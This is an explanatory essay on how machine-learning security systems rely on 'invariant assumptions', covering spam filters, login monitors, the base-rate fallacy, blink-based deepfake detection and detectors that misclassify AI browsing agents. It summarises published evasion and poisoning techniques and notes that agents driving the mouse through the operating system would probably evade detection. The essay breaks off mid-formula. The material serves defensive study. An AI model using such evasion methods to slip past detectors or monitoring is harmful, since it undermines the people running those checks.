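# Invariant assumptions in machine-learning security systems and how attackers exploit them

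## How learned security systems separate legitimate users from attackers

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Security engineers use it to tell legitimate users from attackers when there is too much activity for staff to review by hand. Spam filters sort email, login monitors judge whether the person typing a correct password owns the account, and intrusion detectors watch network activity. Many of these systems rely on an invariant assumption, the belief that nearly all legitimate users show a certain feature and that attackers seldom do. Designers are drawn to such assumptions largely because of arithmetic, which takes a few terms to explain.

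### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

A feature is a measurable property of the thing being judged. The features of an email may be the words in it, and those of a login may be the network (IP) address it comes from, the browser's description of itself and the time of day. The software has access only to these values, not to the person behind the login.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple one, the statistical spam filter SpamBayes. In training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and from those counts computes a score for the word, roughly the probability that a message containing it is spam. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the message's words into one number, using the simplifying assumption that words occur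 independently of one another. It labels the message spam if that number is above an upper cut-off, legitimate if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" otherwise.

An anomaly detector learns only what is normal. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the strategy as treating anything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. The detector needs no examples of attacks and may catch new kinds of attack. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, as when a customer on holiday uses a new phone.

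Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, built a login monitor along these lines and tested it on data from the professional network LinkedIn. It runs after the password check, so every login it scores already has the right password. If one leaves out an optional term for addresses with a bad reputation, the suspicion score for user $u$ is

$$S_u = \left(\prod_{k} \frac{p(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid u, \text{legitimate})}\right)\cdot\frac{p(u \mid \text{attack})}{p(u \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

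where $x_k$ is the value of the $k$-th feature. Each fraction in the product compares how common a value is among all logins with how common it is in this user's own history. Suppose 30% of all logins use a certain browser and Anna uses it for 90% of hers: that fraction is 0.33. If she comes from her usual network, which carries 10% of all logins and 80% of hers, the next fraction is 0.125, and the product is about 0.04. If the same browser turns up on a foreign network that carries 2% of all logins and, by the monitor's estimate, 0.1% of Anna's, the product is about 6.7, or 160 times as high. The last factor depends on the account. When every account is an equally likely target, people who log in rarely start from a higher score.

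A new address would otherwise make the denominator zero, so the monitor reserves some probability for values it has not seen. With nine logins from nine different addresses and room for three unknown ones, each known or unknown address gets a probability of 1/12. The monitor also gives an unknown address more probability if it belongs to an internet provider or country that the user has used before. This method needs no labelled attacks, although a service that has labelled takeovers can use them to improve the score, which makes the monitor more like a classifier.

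### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn scores into decisions, somebody must set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate users or events that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through.

The scores of legitimate users and attackers overlap, because some legitimate logins look odd and some attacks look ordinary. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also flags more legitimate users, such as people logging in on holiday, while raising it lets more of both through. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that classifies anyone with a large red nose as a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. No threshold is inherently right. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, gives the example of a mailbox where only 0.01%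 of messages are spam and the natural-looking choice of flagging anything at least 50% likely to be spam works badly.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, measured the trade-off by running Freeman's model over 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a sign-on service belonging to the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. An alarm meant an extra check, such as verifying an email address. They simulated attackers who had the victim's password and varying amounts of other information about the victim. For each type of attacker, they set the alarm threshold to reach a chosen miss rate, then replayed the legitimate logins. The table gives the median number of logins per extra check for a user with twelve logins on record.

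| Miss rate | Attacker with a random address worldwide | Attacker in the victim's country | Attacker who also knows location, device and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | never | 12 | 12 |

Going down any column, legitimate users are checked less often and more attackers get through. Going across, the same level of protection requires more frequent checks of legitimate users as the attacker learns more about them. Telenor's security team also identified 87 real takeovers during the year, which were even harder to stop. A threshold that stopped 78% of them meant checking users at every sixth login, and one that stopped 90% meant checking them at every login.

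Coarse scores can also make a model sensitive to small changes in its threshold. Wiefling and colleagues tested a cruder model that looks only for exact matches in the user's history, and a tiny change in its threshold cut the share of same-country attackers it stopped from 96% to 53%.

Researchers compare detectors by plotting the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve, the AUC. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random legitimate case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Freeman and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.96 with six months of history and only two features, the IP address and the browser description. Catching 89% of the labelled takeovers would still mean challenging the most suspicious 10% of all logins.

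### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

AUC has a blind spot, which is that it takes no account of how rare attacks are. Consider a service with 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 of them attacks, and a detector that catches 98% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate sessions. Both figures look good. The detector raises 980 true alarms. It also flags 1% of 999,000 legitimate sessions, which is 9,990 false alarms, and so

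$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{980}{980 + 9{,}990} = \frac{980}{10{,}970} \approx 9\%$$

Suppose 1,000 of every million events are attacks, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate events. Even if it catches every attack, only 1,000 of its 10,990 alarms, about 9%, are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to roughly half, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 91%. When attacks are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Overlooking the rarity of attacks is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of attacks among all events.

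Axelsson made the argument for intrusion detection with a harsher case, an imagined small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The limit in his scenario is the one security officer who has to investigate the alarms. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and steel mills suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

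More than two decades later, most systems still could not meet the requirement. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false alarm rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019) reports a detector with rates close to those in the worked example. It caught 98% of simulated attacks at a false alarm rate of 1.6% in a test of 78 highly privileged users on a real company network. That rate counts only the machines a user visited for the first time, which keeps the number of alarms down, but the paper still concedes that testing many dozens of accounts daily could produce a significant number of false alarms.

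Researchers themselves can neglect base rates. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for common mistakes and surveyed their authors. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in the field. The paper recommends reporting the share of alarms that are real and computing AUC only over false alarm rates that a deployment could tolerate.

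The false alarm rate a login monitor can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Telenor found 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, about one in 144,000, though it may have missed others. A monitor that flagged 1% of those logins would trigger about 125,000 checks, over 1,400 for each known takeover. No security team could investigate that many, but the monitor could ask those users for a one-time code. Login monitors can therefore tolerate false alarm rates that would overwhelm the security officer Axelsson describes.

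When an alarm leads to rejection or a human investigation, designers have a strong incentive to check for features that almost every legitimate user has. For even half of the alarms in the worked example to be real, the detector can flag at most about one legitimate session in 1,000. If it raises an alarm whenever a particular feature is missing, and one legitimate user in 100 lacks that feature, it will flag about ten times too many legitimate sessions. A check for something almost everybody has, such as a pulse or blinking eyes, can meet this limit and look excellent on past data, but this performance does not show whether attackers will continue to lack the feature.

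### The assumption that the future resembles the past

The 98% in the worked example normally comes from a test on past attacks. Using it to predict future performance relies on what Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption. This is the assumption that the training data and the data the system meets in use come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up in the same proportions. Under that assumption, a designer can pick the rule that makes the fewest errors on old examples and expect it to do about as well on new ones.

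The assumption fails a little in any setting, because browsers get updates and people move house. In security, attackers also benefit from making it fail. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) distinguishes two ways they can do this: presenting inputs unlike anything in the training data, or finding one input that the system gets wrong and sending it repeatedly. The second is especially damaging in the worked example, because the 2% miss rate is an average over many different attacks. If every attacker reuses one of the sessions that slipped through, the detector catches none of the 1,000 and still raises its 9,990 false alarms. A miss rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the detector, and it can change even when the detector stays the same.

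An early evaluation of intrusion detectors run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides some evidence of this. Axelsson notes that the detectors caught a much smaller share of attacks when the attacks were new to them. Their false alarm rates did not rise to match, and he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic.

Goodfellow observes that if the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but if the defender moves first and the attacker then adapts, defence becomes extremely difficult. A defender who deploys a check has moved first. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how this happened with spam. Filters read the text of messages, so in 2005 spammers began putting the text inside attached images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text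 from pictures, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat both.

Attackers can change an attack so that a trained system misjudges it, which is called evasion, or change the data the system learns from, which is called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage.

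Huang and colleagues demonstrated poisoning against both kinds of system. They sent SpamBayes messages containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter had retrained on them, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. They also added slightly more traffic each week to a network monitored by an anomaly detector, which gradually came to accept large volumes as normal and missed a later flooding attack. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks but were harder to notice.

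A system that keeps learning from new activity can start to confuse attackers with legitimate users. If a login monitor admits an intruder once, the intruder's IP address and browser become part of the victim's history, so the intruder's next visit looks more familiar.

Evasion is the main concern for invariant assumptions because it exploits the assumption behind a learned rule without changing the rule. It is also easier for the attacker, who needs no influence over the training data and can often work with the access that any user has. Huang and colleagues observed that known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be evasion, with spammers disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones. Evasion is common outside email too. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-verification company whose face recognition several US state agencies used for benefit claims, found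 more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's pictures.

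## What it means to treat a feature as invariant

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or synthesised someone's face. Early in 2018 a face-swapping program called DeepFake became publicly available, and forged videos soon appeared on YouTube. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, tested for blinking, which living people do and the faces in these videos did not. Their test is simple and contains every part of an invariant assumption.

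### The blinking test

People at rest blink involuntarily about 17 times a minute, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Face generators learn from photographs, though, and few photographs show closed eyes. Li and colleagues estimated that a snapshot with an exposure of 1/30 of a second would catch a person mid-blink about 7.5% of the time, and people seldom publish those photos. As a result, the faces these generators produce tend not to blink.

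To use this, they wrote software that finds the face in each frame of a video, cuts out the eyes and passes them to a neural network. The network estimates whether the eyes are open or closed, taking earlier frames into account, and a brief closure counts as a blink.

Li and colleagues' highest figure, an AUC of 0.99, measures how well their network tells closed eyes from open ones, not how well it detects deepfakes. They measured it on real videos containing 32 blinks, where a simpler method based on the ratio of an eye's height to its width reached 0.79. In the published version of the paper, they tested deepfake detection separately by running the blink counter over 49 real clips, mostly interviews and presentations about ten seconds long, and 49 fakes they had made with DeepFake. The counter found 34.1 blinks a minute in the real clips and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 a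 minute, which they took as the normal human rate. They did not report how many real clips also fell below it, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

In *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, an article for general readers, Lyu claimed a detection rate of over 95%, again without giving a false alarm rate. He also warned that the test would not last, because forgers could add blinking by including photographs of closed eyes in the training data or by training on video.

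A few weeks after the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes whose subjects opened and closed their eyes more normally, according to a press account that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). By 2020 the gap had narrowed. *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020) reports 2.2 blinks per ten seconds in fakes and 4.8 in real videos. The rate for fakes is about 13 blinks a minute, so the average fake in that collection would have passed the threshold that every fake failed in 2018.

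Later tests measured the decline on standard collections of deepfakes. A blink-based detector described in *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* was right 82% of the time on TIMIT-DF, an older collection, and 69% of the time on the newer Celeb-DF. When it was trained on the older fakes and tested on the newer ones, its accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. It still caught 75% of the fakes, but only because it flagged most videos, including two-thirds of the real ones. A related 2022 paper, *Process-Driven Modelling of Media Forensic Investigations*, tested a detector built on Li and colleagues' network. On held-out Celeb-DF videos, the detector's agreement with the correct labels was almost no better than chance. When the researchers plotted the eye movements in a fake against those in its source video, the two curves were nearly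 identical.

Nobody has shown that the blink test caused this. Some forgers may have read the draft, but generators were improving anyway, and a method that copies facial movement more closely will also copy blinks. The cause makes little difference to a defender. By January 2026, *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026) reported that the distortions around the eyes and jawline that once served as evidence had also disappeared.

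### The definition and its premises

Let $F$ be a feature, such as "blinks at a normal rate". A system makes an invariant assumption about $F$ when its decision to let somebody through relies on

$$P(F \mid \text{legitimate}) \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(F \mid \text{attacker}) \approx 0.$$

The first expression is the share of legitimate users who show the feature, and the second is the share of attackers who do. The defender then argues that whoever lacks $F$ is probably an attacker and whoever shows it is probably not. For this to work in practice, three premises have to hold:

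1. Universality: nearly every legitimate user shows $F$, and goes on showing it.
2. Exclusivity: attackers seldom show $F$, even once they know that the system checks for it.
3. Faithful measurement: the system registers $F$ when, and only when, it is really there.

Each premise needs its own evidence. In the blinking case, the AUC of 0.99 supports only faithful measurement. Studies of how often people blink support universality, and the comparison of 34.1 with 3.4 blinks a minute supports exclusivity, at least for the fakes of early 2018.

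Universality also depends on how the designer defines $F$. Nearly everyone blinks, but "blinks at least 10 times a minute in a ten-second clip" is a much stronger requirement. If blinks came at random moments at the resting rate of 17 a minute, about 23% of ten-second clips would contain at most one blink and fail it. The rate rises to about 26 a minute in conversation and drops to about 4.5 while reading, and Li and colleagues remarked that politicians on camera are probably often reading.

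Exclusivity is the hardest premise to support with data, because it has to hold for attackers who know about the check. Past attackers had no reason to show $F$, so a test on their attacks estimates $P(F \mid \text{attacker, check unknown})$. The system's performance after release depends on $P(F \mid \text{attacker, check known})$. Collecting more old attacks improves the estimate of the first probability but not the second. The 49 fakes in the blinking experiment all came from one program, so as evidence about attackers they were closer to one observation than to 49.

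A detector can look good for years if researchers keep testing it on old attacks. In 2022, blink detection scored close to chance on Celeb-DF. The same year, *Using cascade CNN-LSTM-FCNs to identify AI-altered video based on eye state sequence* reported accuracies of 87% to 96% for a new blink detector on FaceForensics++, a collection of mostly earlier fakes. The two results are consistent because the fakes came from different forgers.

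Before release, a designer can ask why attackers lack the feature. Lyu's explanation for the missing blinks was that the training photographs happened to show open eyes, which a forger can fix. The answer is more reassuring when the attack cannot work with $F$ present. A later section discusses that possibility.

### What imitation does to the numbers

Suppose 99% of legitimate users and 2% of attackers show $F$, the system measures it perfectly, and it rejects everyone who lacks it. The false alarm rate is 1% and the system catches 98% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, seeing $F$ multiplies the odds that a user is legitimate by

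$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{legitimate})}{P(F \mid \text{attacker})} = \frac{0.99}{0.02} \approx 50.$$

If attackers learn to show $F$ in 90% of their attempts, the system catches only 10% of attacks. The false alarm rate is still 1% because legitimate users have not changed. The multiplier falls to $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$, so showing the feature is barely evidence that a session is legitimate. The table shows this decline for the service in the earlier base-rate example, which has 1,000 attacks per million sessions.

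| Attackers who show $F$ | Attacks caught | Multiplier on the odds of legitimacy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 50 | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.9 | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1% |

Once 90% of attacks show the feature, the number of attackers getting through has risen from 20 to 900, but the number of alarms has dropped by only 8%, from 10,970 to 10,090. A defender who watches the alarm count may not notice the rise, because the day looks almost normal or perhaps like one with slightly fewer attacks.

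The check can still be worth keeping after most attackers have learned to imitate $F$. Lacking $F$ remains suspicious, because 10% of attackers lack it compared with 1% of legitimate users, and the check still stops attackers who made no effort to imitate it. Whether that justifies turning away 1% of legitimate users depends on how many such attackers there are and how much a rejection harms the user.

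The example assumed perfect measurement. Write $M$ for the event that the system registers the feature, whether or not it is there. If the measurement errs equally often for both groups, then for legitimate users

$$P(M \mid \text{legit}) = P(M \mid F)\,P(F \mid \text{legit}) + P(M \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F \mid \text{legit}).$$

Suppose the system registers the feature 98% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it is absent. Then $P(M \mid \text{legit}) = 0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.970$, so the false alarm rate triples from 1% to 3%. The same calculation for the original attackers raises the miss rate only from 2% to 2.9%. Ordinary measurement errors therefore mostly hurt legitimate users. But assuming the same error rates for both groups is optimistic, because attackers can seek out the cases that the system gets wrong.

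### Passwords, shifting data and models that ignore too much

A password also fits the two probabilities, if $F$ is "enters the right password", but attackers lack it for a different reason. Knowing that websites check passwords doesn't help an attacker who doesn't have the password for the account. A user whose password leaks can choose a new one. Cryptographic keys are similar in both respects. But everyone blinks in plain view, so a forger who learns to reproduce blinking can use it against every victim, and the defender cannot ask the public to do something else instead.

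Some features lie in between because they differ from person to person but are not very secret. Anna's usual browser is one example, which the login monitor described earlier checks against her own history. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a similar approach to deepfakes. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, his group models 780 facial, gestural and vocal features of one person, such as the asymmetry of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy's smile. The group does not release its code, hoping to slow down forgers, and so treats the check itself as a secret. But if that secret leaked, Zelenskyy's features could not be replaced the way a password can.

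An invariant assumption is also narrower than the stationarity assumption, because it concerns a single feature. Browser updates break stationarity but do not affect a check for a pulse. In the worked example, the check failed even though nothing about legitimate users had changed. Designers often choose a feature like blinking because they expect other things to change. They are usually right that people will go on blinking, but this can make the whole assumption seem safer than it is, because it does not follow that blinking is exclusive to real people.

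The word "invariance" has another meaning in machine learning, where it is a property of the model. A model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Some invariance is useful, since a face recogniser should ignore the lighting. But Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image classifiers ignore far too much. They defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input $x^*$ for which

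$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad\text{although}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x),$$

where $D$ is the classifier's decision and $o$ is the correct answer, as a human judge might give it. More familiar adversarial examples work the other way round: a tiny alteration changes the classifier's decision while the correct answer stays the same.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) describes a classifier that converts an image into numbers without losing any information. It uses some of the numbers to choose among 1,000 categories and ignores the rest. Because the conversion is reversible, the researchers could combine the numbers it uses from one picture with the numbers it ignores from another, then convert the result back into an image. That image looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first in all 1,000 categories. A different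 attack produced the same failure in a standard network. The paper attributes the failure to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for finding features that predict the label but gives it no reason to use all the relevant ones. A learned detector may therefore rely on a few features that no designer chose.

A classifier can have high test accuracy and still be invariant to features that determine the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that distinguishes points on a small sphere from points on a larger one in 500 dimensions, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. Yet an attacker who changes only those 10 coordinates can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's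 answer.

Some defences against small alterations make a classifier more likely to miss changes that matter. One such defence for handwritten digits rounds every pixel to black or white to remove faint changes, but this can also give the classifier identical inputs for a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person. When Jacobsen and colleagues altered digits within the limits that such defences are supposed to tolerate, people agreed that the digit had changed in 55% of cases under one measure of distance and 21% under another. In those cases, models trained to resist small changes matched the human answer less than 58% and 5% of the time respectively. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that the trade-off between resisting small changes and noticing meaningful ones is general,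 and successfully attacked even models with a mathematical guarantee against small changes.

Both meanings apply to a detector that checks a single feature. Its output depends only on $F$, so it is invariant to everything else about the video, including whether the person in it is real. A deepfake that blinks is an invariance-based adversarial example against the blink test because the detector still outputs "real" when the correct answer has changed to "fake".

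### How common such assumptions are

Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad (2016), in *SoK*, surveyed research from 2008 to early 2016 that applied machine learning to security, almost all of it from leading conferences. For several areas, they listed the assumptions that the papers share.

| Area | Shared assumption |
|---|---|
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | Bots behave differently from people, whose behaviour is more complex |
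| Domain names | Malicious uses of the domain-name system are distinct from legitimate ones |
| Web applications | Malicious activity differs from normal activity, which changes little |
| Flooding attacks | Attack traffic has different patterns from normal traffic |
| PDF files | Malicious files have a different internal structure from harmless ones |
| Intrusion detection | Malicious behaviour is fundamentally different from normal behaviour |

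Most of these are looser than the definition above, because they state that two groups differ without naming the feature or putting a number on it. Individual detectors have to be more specific. Jiang and colleagues tabulated the key assumptions of eight intrusion-detection studies, and only two are clearly invariant assumptions. One is that attackers ignore the boundaries between the communities that ordinary users form on a network. The other, from a study of fake reviews, is that honest reviewers arrive at random and that their arrivals are unrelated to the ratings they give. A third study assumes the opposite, that attackers need not behave differently from legitimate users, since they may avoid sending large numbers of probes. The other five entries mostly concern methods or data. The better evidence that invariant assumptions are common therefore comes from those shared across whole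 areas.

The survey offers more evidence about exclusivity. Jiang and colleagues sorted the papers by type of attacker, and about 77% assumed one who does not try to evade detection. Only two papers considered an attacker who both evades the detector and tries to corrupt or mislead it. When researchers did allow for evasion, the shared assumptions often failed. For PDF files, attackers with some knowledge of the detector got past it, and later work automated the evasion. For flooding attacks, one paper described an adversary who can generate traffic attributes as plausible as genuine ones.

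These figures describe published research, and commercial products may differ. Universality hardly appears among the shared assumptions. Only the shared assumption for web applications includes any claim that legitimate activity stays the same.

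## Legitimate users who lack the expected feature

Universality can fail without any attacker. Almost everyone has a face and buys things, but a deployed system checks something narrower, such as whether a face fits its model of faces or whether this month's purchases resemble last year's.

### People who never had the feature

Some people with facial differences told the magazine WIRED that failed face checks had shut them out of public services, according to Schneier on Security's *Failures in Face Recognition*. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, an article on online age checks, describes some causes. Vitiligo changes the shading that a face model relies on, and alopecia removes the eyebrows and eyelashes that software uses to find a face. A tremor blurs the picture, and a liveness check (software that tests whether a living person is in front of the camera) can mistake the blur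 for a spoofing attempt. These accounts show that the failures happen, but not how often.

An average error rate can hide this kind of exclusion. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate attempts. If the errors are random, a user who tries twice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rejected both times. If the check always rejects the same people, retrying doesn't help and 1 in 100 users is locked out.

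Bot detectors can mistake people who use privacy tools for bots. *BOTracle* (2024), a framework for telling bots from people, relies on the general assumption that human users do not alter the text their browser uses to identify itself. Some privacy tools do alter what a browser reveals, and *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) measured how this affects rules that flag browser attributes that should not occur together, such as a time zone that does not match the network address. Adding these rules to two commercial detectors raised the share of bot requests caught from 55% to 77% for one and from 47% to 71% for the other. But the rules also flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. They raised occasional false alarms for Brave, which disguises some attributes, and none for Safari or two popular ad blockers, because these block trackers without disguising the browser.

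The researchers expect this to affect few people, since Tor probably has less than 1% of the browser market. But in the earlier worked example, a detector could flag at most about one legitimate session in 1,000 if half its alarms were to be real. If Tor accounted for just 0.1% of legitimate sessions, flagging them all would reach that limit.

### Profiles that age

Many systems compare users with a profile recorded at enrolment, so they also assume that users stay the same. But people's typing changes within weeks. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared four matching methods using data from 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. They measured each method's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate and the miss rate are the same.

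When users enrolled and were tested in the same week, the equal error rate for typing-based authentication was between 14.6% and 27.2%, depending on the method. With seven weeks in between, it was between 25.5% and 37.1%. For the best method, the share of legitimate attempts wrongly rejected rose from about one in seven to one in four, and the share of impostor attempts wrongly accepted rose by the same amount. These figures assume a new threshold for each time gap. If a system kept its original threshold, most of the extra errors would probably fall on legitimate users, because their typing has drifted from the stored profile.

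When a Covid-19 lockdown came in the fifth week, participants switched from university computers to their own. The switch raised the probability of an error by about half a percentage point, much less than the 1.7 points that each week added. Even without drift, typing rhythm was a weak test. Limiting impostors to a 1% success rate would have meant rejecting 80% to 95% of genuine attempts, although the two neural-network methods might have done better with more training.

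Voices change more slowly. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) tested speaker recognition on recordings of 393 members of the Israeli parliament made between 2009 and 2025. The strongest model's equal error rate rose from 2.15% to 4.58% when the recordings were 15 years apart. Only 47 speakers had recordings more than ten years apart, and recording conditions probably changed too, so ageing may not explain the whole rise. Fingerprints seem to be steadier still. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 15,000 people for up to twelve years and found minimal degradation when image quality was controlled.

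### The sudden shift of 2020

In spring 2020, large numbers of people changed their habits at once. According to Visa, many fraud-detection tools look for out-of-pattern spending, and most spending during the pandemic was out of pattern, so the proportion of false alarms rose. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported that banks were also seeing a sharp increase in fraud, so their detectors were performing worse while there was more fraud to catch.

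In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) measured the shift using card payments from a major French bank. They trained a classifier on 2018 payments in two countries, then tested it on other 2018 payments and on payments from the 2020 dataset.

| | Country A, 2018 | Country A, 2020 | Country B, 2018 | Country B, 2020 |
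|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Share of flagged payments that were fraud | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

The lower row uses a threshold that flags exactly as many payments as there are frauds. At that threshold the classifier had become almost useless, which the AUC only partly reflects.

The pandemic is not the only possible explanation, because the bank's data came from two separately compiled datasets and fraudsters had two years to change their methods. Thimonier and colleagues also tested detectors trained only on legitimate payments, which should perform about as well as before if only the fraudsters have changed. Two of these were fairly stable, but their AUC never exceeded 0.65. The AUC of another, which compares each payment with its nearest neighbours, fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in country A and from 0.66 to 0.49 in country B. This drop fits a change in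 legitimate payments, though frauds that had come to look more ordinary would have the same effect.

Other evidence suggests that the damage was uneven. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), about 35% of 26 surveyed banks reported worse model performance. The question covered every use of machine learning, including credit models, and recorded the size of the effect only as small or large. In an article reposted as The Lowdown Blog's *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (2020), David Excell, founder of the fraud-detection company Featurespace, said that its models had not suffered too badly. He said that people's old spending habits had contracted, and that they had stopped buying expensive items or shopping in new places, which are the behaviours that raise suspicion. His engineers had to step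 in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools.

### Customers who send an AI agent

A customer can now ask an AI agent to browse a shop and place the order. The customer is legitimate, but nobody is moving the mouse. A detector that relies on human behaviour can only classify the session as human or bot, and neither label describes a legitimate customer acting through software.

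In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on 5,000 human and bot sessions. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software), and the bot sessions were synthetic. They then ran the detectors on 1,025 real sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool.

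| Detector | Agent sessions labelled human | Agent sessions labelled bot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Transformer for tabular data (SAINT) | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% | 100% |

Choudhary and colleagues present the middle column as the failure, because it shows agents getting past a bot detector. For a shop whose customers use agents, the right-hand column is just as troubling. If these had been real shoppers' agents, a shop that blocked bots would have turned away 61% to 100% of them. The rest would have got in because they happened to resemble people, rather than because anyone had authorised them.

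The researchers then retrained the detectors with a third class, "agent". Three types of model, each trained ten times on different samples of the data, identified every agent session and never classified a person or bot as an agent. The researchers had expected to recognise agents by their pauses while the language model runs and the bursts of action that follow, but none of the features designed to capture that rhythm was needed. Playwright does not produce the stream of small mouse movements and scroll-wheel signals that a physical device does, and two features, the rate of mouse movements and the variation in how long clicks last, were enough to catch every agent.

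The paper attributes the original gap to the missing label, but according to its own footnote, a two-class detector trained on agents labelled as bots would classify them as bots. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the first detectors lacked examples of agents. The third label is useful because it lets a site treat agents differently from bots.

The perfect score also comes from a narrow benchmark, with one language model, one automation tool and ten tasks. The people in it were only solving CAPTCHAs, so they never typed or scrolled. Agent detection stayed perfect when every typing and scrolling feature was removed, so the score does not depend on those features, but the human and agent sessions may still have been recorded differently. The benchmark did not include agents that control the mouse through the operating system instead of the browser's automation channel, and the researchers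 expect that these would probably evade the detector. It also contains no live traffic, so it cannot show how often real visitors' agents would be misjudged. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven browsing agents, has similar limits and warns that future agents may behave more like people.

Recognising a software agent does not reveal whom it works for, because a thief with a stolen card can use the same software as the card's owner.

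### How exceptions become the way in

An operator who learns that the system is rejecting real customers can reasonably loosen the threshold, exempt the affected group or offer another way to get in, but each of these remedies also helps attackers. *FP-Inconsistent* recommends the third, using a CAPTCHA for anyone the rules flag.

If a system admits anyone who passes either the main check or the fallback, an attacker can pick the easier route. For attackers who choose well,

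$$\text{miss rate} = \max(m_{\text{check}},\, m_{\text{fallback}}),$$

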